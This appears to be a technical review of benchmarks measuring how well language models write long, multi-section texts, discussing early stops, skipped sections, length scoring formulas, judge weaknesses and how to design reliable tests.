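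Some tasks measure missing and wrong items separately. The sales report is scored on the share of questions answered and on the accuracy of the answers. The dictionary is scored on whether the entry exists and on whether it is in the right place. But Xiao and colleagues combine each task's scores with a harmonic mean, which pulls the result towards the lowest score, and their main results give only the combined figure. A report with 50% coverage and 100% accuracy gets 67%, and so does one with 100% coverage and 50% accuracy.

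DeepSeek-R1 had the best overall score of the 23 models, 54.6%. Its score fell from 63.9% for texts of 1,000 tokens to 42.3% for texts of 8,000. GPT-4o dropped further, from 56.2% to 25.0%, and Xiao and colleagues note that it tended to write short replies. Small differences between models mean little because several tasks use a language model as judge. When Xiao and colleagues tried six judges on the same model's news articles, the scores ranged from 10.4% to 28.9%.

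The replies in which Qwen3-32B never left its reasoning phase, 15% of those examined, also come from this benchmark. Xiao and colleagues had set no limit on the reasoning. The reasoning mode still raised the model's overall score from 47.7% to 50.7%. Small reasoning models did much worse. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 14.6%, compared with 30.9% for the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B. The scores alone don't show how much of this gap comes from endless reasoning, because a reply that never reaches its answer simply gets a low mark.

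### Many questions in one reply

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2024) also called their benchmark *LongGenBench*, but it has no planted instructions. Each prompt combines 30 to 80 questions from existing tests. The model must answer all of them in a single reply of at most 4,096 tokens, with the answers numbered and in order, like very short sections.

On school mathematics problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91.1% with one question at a time to 75.6% with 35 at once. Llama 3 8B's fell from 79.6% to 32.5%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash's fell only from 86.2% to 85.0%. The single-question figures come from official reports, so different prompts may explain part of the drops.

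Liu and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same kind of list but asked it to answer just one randomly chosen question. Its accuracy was 74.3%, compared with 55.3% when it had to answer them all, which makes it unlikely that the long list of questions was itself the problem.

They don't describe counting unanswered questions separately, so a skipped question presumably counts as wrong. This makes their finding about position hard to interpret. On the mathematics problems, every model's accuracy declined towards the end of the list, but most replies came close to the token limit, and some may have reached it before the last question. The questions were also ordered from shortest to longest, so the later ones may have been harder.

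### Scores of newer models

Of these four tests, LongWeave has the most recent scores, and the newest models it covers are from the first half of 2025. There seem to be no published results on any of the four for the leading models of 2026. Later studies mostly use the tasks for other purposes. *Cache Me If You Can* (2025) uses LongProc to compare ways of saving memory, with Llama 3.1 8B as the only model. *MemoryRewardBench* (2026) takes material from LongProc and from Wu and colleagues to test reward models, which grade the output of other models. Some of its deliberately flawed samples are correct at the start and end but wrong in the middle, much like a reply with skipped sections.

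Some newer models seem to write much more than older ones. *Lost in Stories* (2026), which tests whether long stories contradict themselves, reports average lengths of 9,050 words for GPT-5 with reasoning and 8,929 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, compared with 1,241 for GPT-4o. Not all newer models write that much. Grok 4 averaged 2,765 words and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp 3,724. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are probably less prone to stopping early than GPT-4o was, but average word counts don't measure whether they would write all 100 floors or put the gym on the right one.

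## Tests that ask for a word count instead of a number of sections

Unlike a diary, which has days to count, an essay or a continuous novel may have no numbered parts. A tester can still ask for a total length and count the words. LIFEBench, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, does this for lengths from a single sentence to a long story. Most of the models tested date from 2024 and the first half of 2025.

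### The design of LIFEBench

Zhang and colleagues started with 360 requests, half in English and half in Chinese: 120 open questions, 120 creative writing tasks, 80 reasoning problems and 40 documents to summarise. They chose requests that suit both short and long replies. For example, a model can name its favourite American president in two words or defend the choice in an essay. A request to add 3 and 5 would not qualify, because it doesn't call for a long reply.

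The test combines each of its 360 requests with ten target lengths, which double from 16 words to 8,192. Each length comes in three versions, in which the reply must be exactly, at most or at least that long, which makes 10,800 prompts in total. One prompt asks how to use Git, a tool for programmers, in at least 1,024 words. For Chinese prompts, the target is a number of characters.

The results cover 26 models, although several are the same model counted twice, with its reasoning mode on and off.

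### Scores at each length

When the prompts asked for an exact length, 23 of the 26 models had an average length score below 60 out of 100. The best was o3-mini with 75.4, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Model | All ten targets | 16 words | 128 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 75.4 | 96.7 | 81.8 | 77.8 | 66.9 | 16.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on | 61.3 | 58.0 | 77.4 | 58.1 | 46.7 | 36.1 |
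| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0 | 80.9 | 72.8 | 37.0 | 54.3 | 39.4 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 57.0 | 67.0 | 69.0 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47.7 | 64.2 | 61.6 | 65.2 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| LongWriter-9B | 37.4 | 35.6 | 37.2 | 30.3 | 45.5 | 33.7 |

For many models, scores drop just after 1,024 words. GPT-4o's score, for example, falls from 69.0 at that length to 16.5 at 2,048 words. No model reaches 40 at 8,192 words.

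The overall averages are a poor measure of performance on long texts, because seven of the ten targets are 1,024 words or less. LongWriter-9B, a 2024 model trained for long output, ranks far above GPT-4o at 8,192 words but well below it overall, because it loses most of its points on shorter requests.

The other two conditions are easier. With "at most", 19 models scored above 90, because any text below the limit gets full marks. GPT-4o scored 100 at every limit from 1,024 words up. With "at least", only six models averaged above 90. Nearly all of the 26 models managed lengths up to 512 words, but 18 scored below 40 at 8,192 words.

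The table below gives the average number of English words the models wrote for exact targets. The scores don't show this, so the averages are calculated from the published deviations and rounded to the nearest hundred.

| Words requested | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 900 |
| o3-mini | 1,100 | 2,200 | 4,300 | 1,600 |
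| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on | 900 | 1,700 | 3,200 | 6,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,500 | 2,800 | 4,800 | 6,800 |
| LongWriter-9B | 1,800 | 2,800 | 4,300 | 5,700 |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 1,000 words whether the prompt asked for 1,024 or 8,192, much as DeepSeek-R1 did in VOLTBench.

By contrast, o3-mini stayed close to the target up to 4,096 words, then wrote only 1,600 when asked for 8,192. Nearly half of its replies at that length were refusals or partial attempts, which explains much of the drop. When the prompt asked for exactly 8,192 words, o3-mini fell 80% short in English and 47% short in Chinese, but when it asked for at least 8,192, the average shortfall was only 12%. Testing only the exact version would have suggested that the model couldn't write that much.

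Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models follow length instructions best, but their results for models tested with and without reasoning are mixed. Reasoning raised the exact-length score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 55.4 to 61.3 and that of Qwen3-235B from 52.1 to 57.7. It made almost no difference to Qwen3-32B, and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower than the ordinary one (44.0 compared with 48.4). Reasoning can also take many more words than the answer itself. When asked for a story of exactly 1,024 words, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 5,910 words of hidden drafts and word counts, and then a story of 1,088 words.

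### Stated output limits and measured lengths

In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues compared the length of models' replies with the maximum output length their developers state. They asked for at least 32,768 words, or close to the stated maximum if that was lower. They excluded the summaries because the source documents were too short, leaving 320 requests. After removing replies with repeated content, they looked at the longest tenth and longest quarter of each model's replies.

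Only seven models, all Claude or Qwen, consistently reached the requested word count in their longest tenth, and only Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-235B did in the longest quarter. But the Qwen models had an easier target than most, because their stated maximum was 8,192 tokens, about 6,100 English words. Claude's target is unclear. Zhang and colleagues list a maximum of 64,000 tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but they left the model out of their other very long requests because output beyond 8,192 tokens was still experimental.

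Those other requests extend the main test to 16,384 and 32,768 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best exact-length score at 16,384 words, writing about 11,000 on average. At 32,768 it wrote less, about 9,500 on average, although its stated maximum of 65,536 tokens is enough for about 49,000 words. When asked for exactly 32,768 words, o3-mini wrote almost nothing, although its stated maximum was 100,000 tokens.

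Zhang and colleagues describe this as a gap between claimed and actual performance. The gap is real, but an output limit doesn't guarantee that the model will write that much when asked.

The limits also affect the main results. Nine of the 26 models had a stated maximum of 8,192 tokens, too few for 8,192 English words. A reply that filled the limit would be about 25% too short and score 29 points. Qwen3-235B with reasoning averaged about 5,900 English words at that target, so the limit may explain most of its shortfall. DeepSeek-R1 had the same limit, but the limit can't explain why it produced 900 words.

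### Task, language and input length

Summaries had the lowest length scores for 19 of the 26 models, while creative writing had the highest for 14. The source documents were 10,000 to 15,000 words long, and models did worst when they had to summarize them in very few words. At the longest targets, summaries came closer to the requested length than the other tasks did, though the results were still poor.

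Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of input length separately. They cut the source documents to under 1,000 words, 1,000 to 5,000 words, or more than 5,000 words, and asked the models to continue the text. Scores fell with longer inputs for 21 of the 26 models, by up to 13.6 points. Yet they write in their appendix that longer inputs help models produce longer texts. These findings could both be true if a long input leads a model to write more whatever the target length, since it would then overshoot the short targets and come closer to the long ones.

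Zhang and colleagues also make conflicting statements about language. The main text says that nearly all models did worse in Chinese, but the appendix concludes that neither language was consistently better. Most models wrote more in Chinese relative to the target. With reasoning on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 27% below the 8,192 target in English but only 2% below it in Chinese. They see this as a possible language bias, but the units may explain part of the difference. Chinese words often have two characters, so a text of 8,192 characters is much shorter than one of 8,192 English words.

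### Earlier tests of length

Two tests from 2024 had already found that models stop far short of long targets. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave eight models a small set of requests for texts of 1,000 to 30,000 words, such as an article on the history of the Roman Empire. Every model's longest outputs were around 2,000 words. When the requested length passed 10,000 words, the average output got shorter because the models refused more often. Bai and colleagues checked that no reply had hit its output limit. They also found that more than 1% of the prompts in WildChat, a public log of ChatGPT conversations, explicitly ask for more than 2,000 words.

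Results were similar on HelloBench, the benchmark by Que and colleagues, where GPT-4o's average shortfall on requests for 16,000 words implies replies of about 1,400 words. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote far more in the later *Lost in Stories*, so the 2,000-word ceiling no longer applies to every model.

For a more varied test, Bai and colleagues built LongBench-Write, which has 120 writing prompts, half in English and half in Chinese. Each prompt states a word count, and 27 of them ask for between 4,000 and 20,000 words. Every reply gets two scores. The length score compares the requested length l with the actual length l′:

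S = 100 · max(0, 1 − (l/l′ − 1)/2) if the text is too short

S = 100 · max(0, 1 − (l′/l − 1)/3) if the text is too long

The length score reaches zero when a text is a third of the requested length or four times the requested length. For the quality score, GPT-4o grades the text on six criteria, such as relevance and coherence, with instructions to ignore its length. The final score is the average of the length and quality scores.

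| Model | Final score, all prompts | Length, 4,000–20,000 words | Quality, 4,000–20,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67.3 | 0 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 | 5.6 | 85.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.7 | 26.0 | 80.9 |
| LongWriter-8B | 79.8 | 77.9 | 79.9 |
| LongWriter-9B | 80.5 | 80.3 | 77.3 |

Reporting length and quality scores separately makes the failure easy to see. GPT-4o wrote good texts that were far too short, although it was also the judge and may have favoured its own writing. The final score hides how short the texts were. GPT-4o and LongWriter-8B are about one point apart overall, even though their length scores differ by 72 points on the longest requests. GPT-4 Turbo would get a final score of 39 on those requests for texts that were all less than a third of the requested length.

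The length scores in LongBench-Write and LIFEBench are not comparable, because LIFEBench penalises short texts much more heavily. A text with half the requested words gets 50 points in LongBench-Write and 8 in LIFEBench. This difference explains most of the gap between LongWriter-9B's scores in the two tests. The model scored 33.7 in LIFEBench when asked for 8,192 words, while Bai and colleagues measured 80.3 in LongBench-Write. Its LIFEBench texts averaged about 5,700 English words, which would earn 78 points under the LongBench-Write formula.

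### What a word count leaves out

Suppose a user asks for an 8,192-word report and gets 4,096 words. The model may have stopped halfway, left out the middle or written every part at half length. All three replies get the same length score, and the user would have to read the report to find out what to ask for next. If the sections were numbered, the headings would reveal the first two failures.

A model can also reach a word count without writing anything useful. When asked for at least 32,768 words, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, got one of the better scores at this length, 12.6, although its replies fell 80% short on average. These figures would fit a mix in which roughly one reply in nine reached the full length and the others reached about a tenth of it. The long replies were probably repetition loops. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some open models repeated themselves until they hit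 the output limit. They mention removing such replies from the test of stated limits but not from this one, so repetition may account for Llama's score.

A separate quality score helps with this problem, since a judge should mark down repetitive text, but it doesn't reveal missing parts. Still, a word count is often the only practical target for a speech, an essay or a news article. Adding numbered sections would make the text easier to check but would also change what the model has to write.

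### A 20,000-word novel without chapters

He and colleagues tested some of the same models on both kinds of target. Besides the VOLTBench tasks with numbered sections, they asked for a continuous novel and a continuous description of a building, each 20,000 words long. The table shows the average word count, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Model | Novel | Building |
|---|---|---|
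| Qwen2.5-7B | 24,068 (7,300) | 15,847 (6,253) |
| LongWriter-8B | 502 (355) | 7,107 (1,893) |
| GPT-4o mini | 447 (97) | 631 (306) |

Asking for a word count instead of 100 chapters doesn't make every model write more. Qwen2.5-7B wrote novels far longer than the 445 words it averaged with chapters, but LongWriter-8B wrote less without chapters, as did GPT-4o mini, which had averaged 959 words with them.

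The length of Qwen2.5-7B's novels is also hard to interpret. He and colleagues write that the model consistently falls short at longer targets, but the novels average 24,068 words, which is 20% over the target. A language model gave the novels 94.3% for quality. However, their base model's output was highly repetitive elsewhere, and He and colleagues don't give a repetition rate for the novels, so it is unclear how much of the text was new.

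The result also conflicts with LIFEBench, where the same model averaged only about 2,300 words when asked for at least 8,192. LIFEBench capped the model's output at its stated maximum of 8,192 tokens, but 2,300 words is well below that cap. The stated maximum was not a hard limit for this open model, since the novels took about 32,000 tokens each, four times as many.

LongWriter-8B's 502 words are just as surprising, because He and colleagues took the prompt asking for a novel from Bai and colleagues, who had measured maximum lengths of 10,000 to 20,000 words for their LongWriter models. The two groups may have run the model differently, for example with other settings or another chat format. Until someone repeats the test with the same prompt and settings, neither figure is a reliable estimate of how much LongWriter-8B writes for that prompt.

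## What a test needs in order to catch these failures

Most gaps in the published tests are easy to close. To find out whether a model will write all 40 days of Jeff's diary, a tester needs a short script, more runs than most studies have used, and a log of why each reply ended.

### Section targets within the model's reach

Asking for only one number of sections shows only whether the model fails at that number, so a test should raise the number in steps. Doubling it from 5 to 320 covers a wide range with seven prompts.

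The largest target must fit within the model's output limit. Otherwise the tester can't tell an early stop from an impossible task. Some of VOLTBench's larger requests have this problem. At Google's most cautious ratio, 60 words per 100 tokens, a 200-word section takes about 333 tokens and 320 sections take about 107,000. A limit of 128,000 tokens then leaves about 21,000 for headings and hidden reasoning. For a model limited to 65,536 tokens, the series should end at 160 sections, or about 53,000 tokens.

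Running every target is worthwhile even after the model starts to fail, because GPT-4o mini wrote more chapters when asked for 200 than when asked for 100. Extra targets are useful around the point where complete replies become rare. DeepSeek-R1 finished 20 chapters but not 50, so someone planning a book of 30 can't tell whether it would finish.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose a tester runs the 40-day prompt five times and gets no complete diary. The true completion rate could still be well above zero. The exact 95% interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, extends up to the rate p at which five failures in a row would have only a 2.5% chance:

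(1 − p)⁵ = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/5) ≈ 52%

A model that finished the diary half the time could therefore produce this result by chance. With three runs, which is all that some VOLTBench averages seem to cover, the interval would reach 71%.

| Complete replies | Exact 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% to 52% |
| 4 of 5 | 28% to 99.5% |
| 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% to 17% |
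| 10 of 20 | 27% to 73% |
| 0 of 50 | 0% to 7% |

Five runs per model are also too few for most comparisons, because even a gap of four complete diaries to one can arise by chance. Two equally reliable models with five complete diaries between them would show a gap at least that wide about 21% of the time.

Rare failures take the most runs to catch. If a model abandons one diary in ten, a test of five runs will miss the problem 59% of the time, and it takes 29 runs to bring that below 5%. GPT-4o mini showed this kind of occasional failure on function libraries, where probably four runs were complete and one fell far short.

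Twenty runs per target is a reasonable compromise. For the seven targets above, it means 12,700 diary entries, or about 3.4 million tokens if the model writes them all. These runs test only one wording of the prompt. Wu and colleagues found that the completion rate can change with the wording, so the tester should repeat at least one target with other wordings and report the results for each separately.

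### Runs that have to stay in the count

The tester should fix the number of runs in advance and count every reply, including empty ones and refusals, because leaving those failures out makes a model look more reliable than it is.

In one experiment, He et al. ran Qwen2.5-7B 20 times on a 50-section task at temperatures of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and reported that the length varied by only about 7% to 13% of the mean. But they calculated this after removing "catastrophic failures", which are the runs a user would most want to know about.

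A tester should replace only the runs in which the provider returned a technical error, such as a lost connection, instead of a reply. The log should still record those runs. A reply blocked by a safety filter should stay in the count, under its own stop reason, because the same prompt might trigger the filter again.

### A minimum length and a keyword for every section

A heading with one sentence under it shouldn't count as a completed diary day, so the prompt should set a minimum length and the program should count the words under each heading. But with a strict minimum of 200 words, a diary with 190 words per day would score zero. Reporting how many days reach each of two thresholds, such as 100 and 200 words, shows whether the model left days out or shortened them.

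Checking length alone doesn't catch repeated text, so each section also needs something a program can look for. The simplest choice is a randomly chosen keyword, such as "lantern" for day 11 and "passport" for day 12. If the model copies day 5 under the heading for day 25, the keyword for day 25 will be missing. Every section needs a keyword because some models write only the sections with planted instructions.

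The list of keywords could make skipping less likely, however, because it gives the model a numbered outline of the whole diary. Running one target without the list would show how much difference it makes.

### Checking the heading parser by hand

When a model changes its heading style partway through, a parser can count a complete diary as one that stopped early. Suppose the model writes "Day 11" and then "Twelfth day", and spells out the number in every later heading. A parser that matches only digits would report 11 sections.

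The word counts would reveal the mistake, because the parser would assign all the remaining text to day 11, which would appear to have 6,000 words. If the model had stopped there, day 11 would have about 200. If the keyword "passport" turns up in the text assigned to day 11, the parser has probably missed the heading for day 12. A repetition loop can also produce a very long last section, but that section is unlikely to contain the later keywords in order.

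These signs don't replace reading the replies. The tester should list the headings in a random sample of replies by hand and compare them with the parser's list. The sample needs to include replies that the parser marked as complete, since a table of contents can cause it to mark an incomplete reply that way. Even if the parser makes no mistakes on 50 replies, its true error rate could be as high as 7%, by the same calculation as for complete diaries. It also makes sense to read every reply with no recognised headings, a gap in the numbering or one unusually long section.

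This check should use different replies from those used to write the parser. If someone adjusts a pattern until it handles 30 diaries correctly, its success on those diaries is weak evidence that it will work on others.

### What the prompt itself may change

All the English prompts that He and colleagues print contain an end marker, an opening for the model to continue, and an instruction not to stop early. Each makes the test easier to run or score but may also affect what the model writes.

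An end marker, such as a line with the word "finished", distinguishes a final reply from one that stops with a question about whether to continue. It doesn't prove that the text is complete, because the story that jumped from Chapter 10 to Chapter 40 also had one. The marker might even encourage such jumps by giving the model a definite ending to write.

Supplying the first heading shows the model which format to use, which makes the headings easier to parse. It also seems to reduce refusals, so the measured refusal rate will be lower than the rate for users who simply type a request. A chat model may repeat the supplied heading or continue straight after it, so the parser has to handle both.

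The "do not stop" wording probably helps, and few users would think to write it. It might also make a model pad its output or repeat itself once it has run out of material. Because He and colleagues use the wording throughout, their main results can't show how large either effect is.

To measure the effects of the three aids, a tester can switch them on and off in every combination, which gives eight versions of the prompt. The comparison works best at a target where the model finishes some replies but not others, because if it always or never finished, every version would get the same completion score.

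A test should log the exact text sent to the model. Such a log would have shown whether the two fantasy stories that He and colleagues present as failed diaries were replies to the story prompt.

### Separating a loop from a cut-off

Every run should record the stop reason, because it shows directly whether a reply reached the output limit. Sometimes a tester has only the text, for example when working with someone else's data. For such cases, van Strien (2026) tested three checks on models that turn scanned pages into text (*Three cheap checks for OCR output stuck in a loop*). Of 26 such models, 19 got stuck in a loop on at least one of 2,165 pages. One wrote "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" 1,490 times for a blank page.

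If two or more replies in a batch share the highest token count, they were probably cut off, because replies that hit the same limit have the same number of tokens. With token counts reported by the server, this check found all 768 cut-off pages in 20 sets of results, with no false alarms. It can't detect a cut-off reply if only one in the batch reached the limit.

A tester who knows the token limit can also convert the saved text back into tokens and count them to see whether the text reached it. The count can differ slightly from the original, so van Strien allowed a margin of eight tokens and found 721 of the 749 cut-off pages. This check would often fail for reasoning models, because their hidden tokens use up part of the limit but don't appear in the saved text.

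The last check detects the loop itself. Repetitive text compresses well, so the program compresses the final 500 characters of any text of at least 3,000 characters, and flags the text if those 500 characters shrink to less than 30% of their original size. It uses only the end because a long normal passage can hide a loop that follows it. The check caught 736 of 749 looped pages, with 51 false alarms in about 40,000 normal ones. These figures are somewhat optimistic, since van Strien chose the thresholds on the same pages. When he left out one model's pages while choosing the thresholds and then tested on those pages, the check caught more loops but produced 143 false alarms.

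A compression check can miss loops that count upwards, because the changing numbers make the text compress less. It might also miss the list of praise in Eliza's story, since the phrases vary. Tables and rows of dots cause false alarms, and structured data, such as user profiles with identical fields, might too. The thresholds would need rechecking on stories and diaries before anyone relied on them.

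A text can be cut off because the model is stuck in a loop or because the text is longer than the limit allows. When van Strien's models transcribed old newspapers, 190 pages hit a limit of 16,384 tokens. Fewer than half of them were loops, and the rest had too much text to fit.

| | Text ends in repetition | No repetition at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reply reached the output limit | Loop: run it again or try another model | Cut-off: raise the limit or lower the target |
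| Model ended the reply itself | Loop that ended on its own: count the sections before it | Complete, stopped early or skipped: check the section numbers |

### What model judges overlook

He et al. told their judge to ignore length, and none of its six criteria covers whether all the chapters are present, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two-chapter fragment could score 88.7%. Such a score may fairly measure the quality of the writing, but it should appear only next to the completion rate.

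Removing the instruction about length might not be enough, because language models often fail to notice missing text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. Each model received a document and a copy with about 10% of the lines or numbers removed, and was asked what was missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 score of 71.2%, and GPT-4o had 42.0%.

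Models found added lines much more easily than deleted ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting any, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code. The researchers suggest that deletions are harder to find because a model's attention mechanism has nothing to attend to where text is missing. Marking each gap with "<missing line>" raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average from 66.9% to 83.3%, which fits this explanation.

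The number sequences are the closest match to a list of section headings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning scored 96.0% on them, but GPT-4o scored 48.1% and DeepSeek-R1 29.5%. A strong judge might therefore notice that Chapters 11 to 39 are missing, especially since Fu and colleagues found that models did better when more of the text was gone. These scores are single measurements without error bars, on models from early 2025 or before. The website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* also lists 14 models, and the leading models of 2026 seem to have no published scores. In any case, a simple program can solve the task perfectly.

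Judging long texts is harder because the judge usually has no complete copy for comparison. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested judges on medical notes written from transcripts of consultations. They compared the scores each judge gave to flawed notes and to correct versions of the same notes. Eight judge designs scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when it contained added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was missing a fact, where chance is 50%.

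Asking the judge to look for omissions hardly helped. When the prompt asked only whether the note was accurate, one design flagged 9.6% of the notes with omissions and 8.9% of the correct ones. When the prompt also asked about completeness, it flagged 40.3% and 31.8%, so the change mostly made it flag more notes, whether or not they had omissions.

Fox and colleagues got better results by having the judge list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. Still, one version flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, along with 6.2% of the correct ones. The team works for a company that sells evaluation tools. The eight original designs ran without reasoning, so reasoning judges may do better.

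Two other studies had similar results. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, found that models reviewing answer keys noticed wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), model judges could barely tell complete medical answers from incomplete ones. None of these studies tested numbered sections, and 29 missing chapters are surely easier to notice than one missing allergy. But a tester doesn't need to risk relying on a model judge here, because the sections are known in advance to be numbered 1 to 40, whereas Fox and colleagues had to extract their list from each transcript.

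A judge remains useful for questions that a program can't answer, such as whether day 35 describes a visit from Jeff's sister. Its accuracy depends heavily on the text it is given. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, compared three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. On one set of claims, all three had a balanced accuracy of 57% to 59% without the source text and 78% to 80% with it, where 50% is chance. Given only the most relevant 11% of the source, a judge still found 98% of the errors it had found with all of it. This supports giving the judge one section and the requirement that applies to it, as Wu and colleagues did, instead of a whole diary and a general question.

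Comparing sections with each other is harder. To find near-copies among 100 chapters, a judge would have to consider 4,950 pairs. In *No More Free Lunch*, Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026) trained a small model separately on 22 tasks. When they lengthened the input from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, its average score fell from 0.91 to 0.79 on tasks that need only a fixed number of passes through the text, but from 0.85 to 0.51 on tasks such as comparing all pairs. A program that counts the phrases two sections share can check all 4,950 pairs without becoming less accurate as it goes.

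### One test run and its log

The specification below is for the 40-day diary and a model with an output limit of 128,000 tokens.

- The prompt asks for 40 entries of at least 200 words, each under a heading of the form "Day 1", and gives one keyword for every day.
- The output limit is set to the model's maximum, and no stop string is registered.
- The other settings stay at the provider's defaults, unless the tester is studying them.
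- The tester runs the prompt 20 times, each in a new conversation, and doesn't ask the model to continue.
- A diary is complete if it has all 40 days in order, each with at least 200 words and its keyword, and doesn't end in a loop.

The example values describe an invented run that wrote days 1 to 10 and then jumped to day 40.

| Field to log | Example |
|---|---|
| Model version, provider and date | Exact name from the API, 5 December 2026 |
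| Prompt | Full text, with the keyword list |
| Settings | Output limit 128,000; default temperature; reasoning on |
| Run | 7 of 20 |
| Stop reason | `end_turn` |
| Output tokens, visible and hidden | 2,900 and 1,200 |
| Reply | Full text, unedited |
| Empty, refused or blocked | No |
| Section numbers, in order | 1 to 10, 40 |
| Distinct sections, unbroken run, highest number | 11, 10, 40 |
| Words in each section | 204, 211, 198, … |
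| Sections with at least 100 and at least 200 words | 11 and 9 |
| Keywords in the right section | 11 of 40 |
| Compressed size of the last 500 characters | 61%, no loop |
| Headings checked by hand | Yes, parser correct |
| Complete | No: days 11 to 39 skipped |

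## Why models stop early or jump ahead

Researchers have proposed several explanations for early stops and skipped sections, involving chance, what a model learned in training, and what happens inside it while it writes. More than one could be true, since a model that has learned to write short replies could also occasionally stop by accident. Most of the evidence comes from models from 2024 and early 2025, often small open ones.

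### A small chance of stopping after every section

The simplest explanation is that a small risk of stopping after each section adds up over a long text. If that risk were 1% and the model stopped only at those points, it would complete 61% of replies meant to have 50 sections, 37% of those meant to have 100 and 0.7% of those meant to have 500.

This explanation also predicts how many sections a model should write on average. If the risk after each section is p and the target is N, the expected number is:

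expected sections = (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ) / p

The result rises with N and levels off at 1/p, so asking for more sections should never produce fewer. GPT-4o mini did the opposite in the story task set by He and colleagues. It wrote about 42 chapters when asked for 50, which fits a risk of 0.76% per chapter. At that risk, it should have written about 70 chapters when asked for 100, but it wrote 7, so the larger number in the prompt must have changed what the model did.

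The runs also vary too little for the risk of stopping to be the same after every chapter. With a constant risk, a model that averaged 7 chapters would have a standard deviation of about 6.5 chapters, but GPT-4o mini's was 1.4. When asked for 50 chapters, DeepSeek-R1 stopped after exactly three in every run. Under a constant risk, the chance of even three runs all stopping there is at most 0.3%.

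A constant risk of stopping after each chapter fits better at targets a model usually reaches. When the target was 50 chapters, Qwen2.5-7B probably wrote two complete stories and one that ended at Chapter 30, which is one stop in 128 opportunities, or less than 1%. When the target was 100, its average and standard deviation fit three runs of 8, 10 and 13 chapters, a risk of about 10% per chapter. A constant risk may therefore describe the occasional failure at a given target, but it doesn't explain why the risk grew more than tenfold when the target doubled.

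### Runs with little or no randomness

Greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring token, provides another test of whether compounding explains early stopping. An end token with a probability of 1% would almost never score highest, so if compounding were the only cause, greedy runs would nearly always finish. He and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B with greedy decoding, and it averaged 14.2 sections out of 50 and 10.3 out of 100. When each text ended, stopping must have been the highest-scoring option, or must have followed from an earlier highest-scoring option, such as starting an invented user message.

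The figure of 10.3 is identical to the average with sampling, so it may be a copying mistake, and the result for 50 sections is better evidence. Both figures are also open to doubt because a greedy model should give the same reply to the same prompt every time, which would make the average for one prompt a whole number. Either the averages cover several prompts or something else varied between runs. One possibility, which He and colleagues mention, is that the way a server groups requests and rounds its arithmetic can change a model's output even without sampling.

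Their 20-run temperature test also used 50 sections. At a temperature of 0.1, where sampling is close to greedy, the model still stopped at about 1,300 words without completing the structure. Higher temperatures produced more repetition loops, and the average length stayed far below the target at every setting.

Greedy decoding produced 612 words for 50 sections, less than half of what the model wrote at a temperature of 0.1, although the two settings should give almost the same results. Different prompts could explain the gap. Both tests are still evidence against chance as the main cause, since removing most or all of the randomness did not produce complete texts, but they give little evidence of what the main cause is.

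### The lengths of replies in the training data

The best evidence for any of the explanations comes from an experiment by Bai and colleagues, because they changed the suspected cause and measured the effect. They suspected that models write short replies because they learned from short replies during instruction tuning. They took 180,000 chat examples and made three smaller sets by removing every example with a reply longer than 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words. They then trained GLM-4-9B, an open model from 2024, on each set and asked each trained model for texts of 500 to 4,000 words.

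| Longest reply in the training set | Share of the examples kept | Longest texts the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

The last two rows are the most informative because their training sets differ by only 1.9% of the examples, or roughly 3,400 replies, yet the longest output doubled. Such a small change in the amount of training data could hardly have caused that. The removed examples may also have differed in other ways, such as topic, but their length is the most likely cause.

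Only about 0.1% of the original examples had replies of more than 2,000 words. *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data* (2024) also treats this shortage as the main obstacle to long output. According to Bai and colleagues, one reason models from different companies had similar length limits is that developers often build training sets from the replies of existing models. A new model can therefore inherit an older model's typical reply length.

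*WritingBench* (2025), a test of writing across many subjects, found a similar ceiling of about 3,000 tokens (some 2,250 words) for most models. The two exceptions were Qwen-Max and LongWriter. *WritingBench* attributes their longer output to changes in architecture, but this seems to be wrong for LongWriter, which has the same architecture as the models it was built from and differs in its training. Its longer output therefore supports the training-length explanation.

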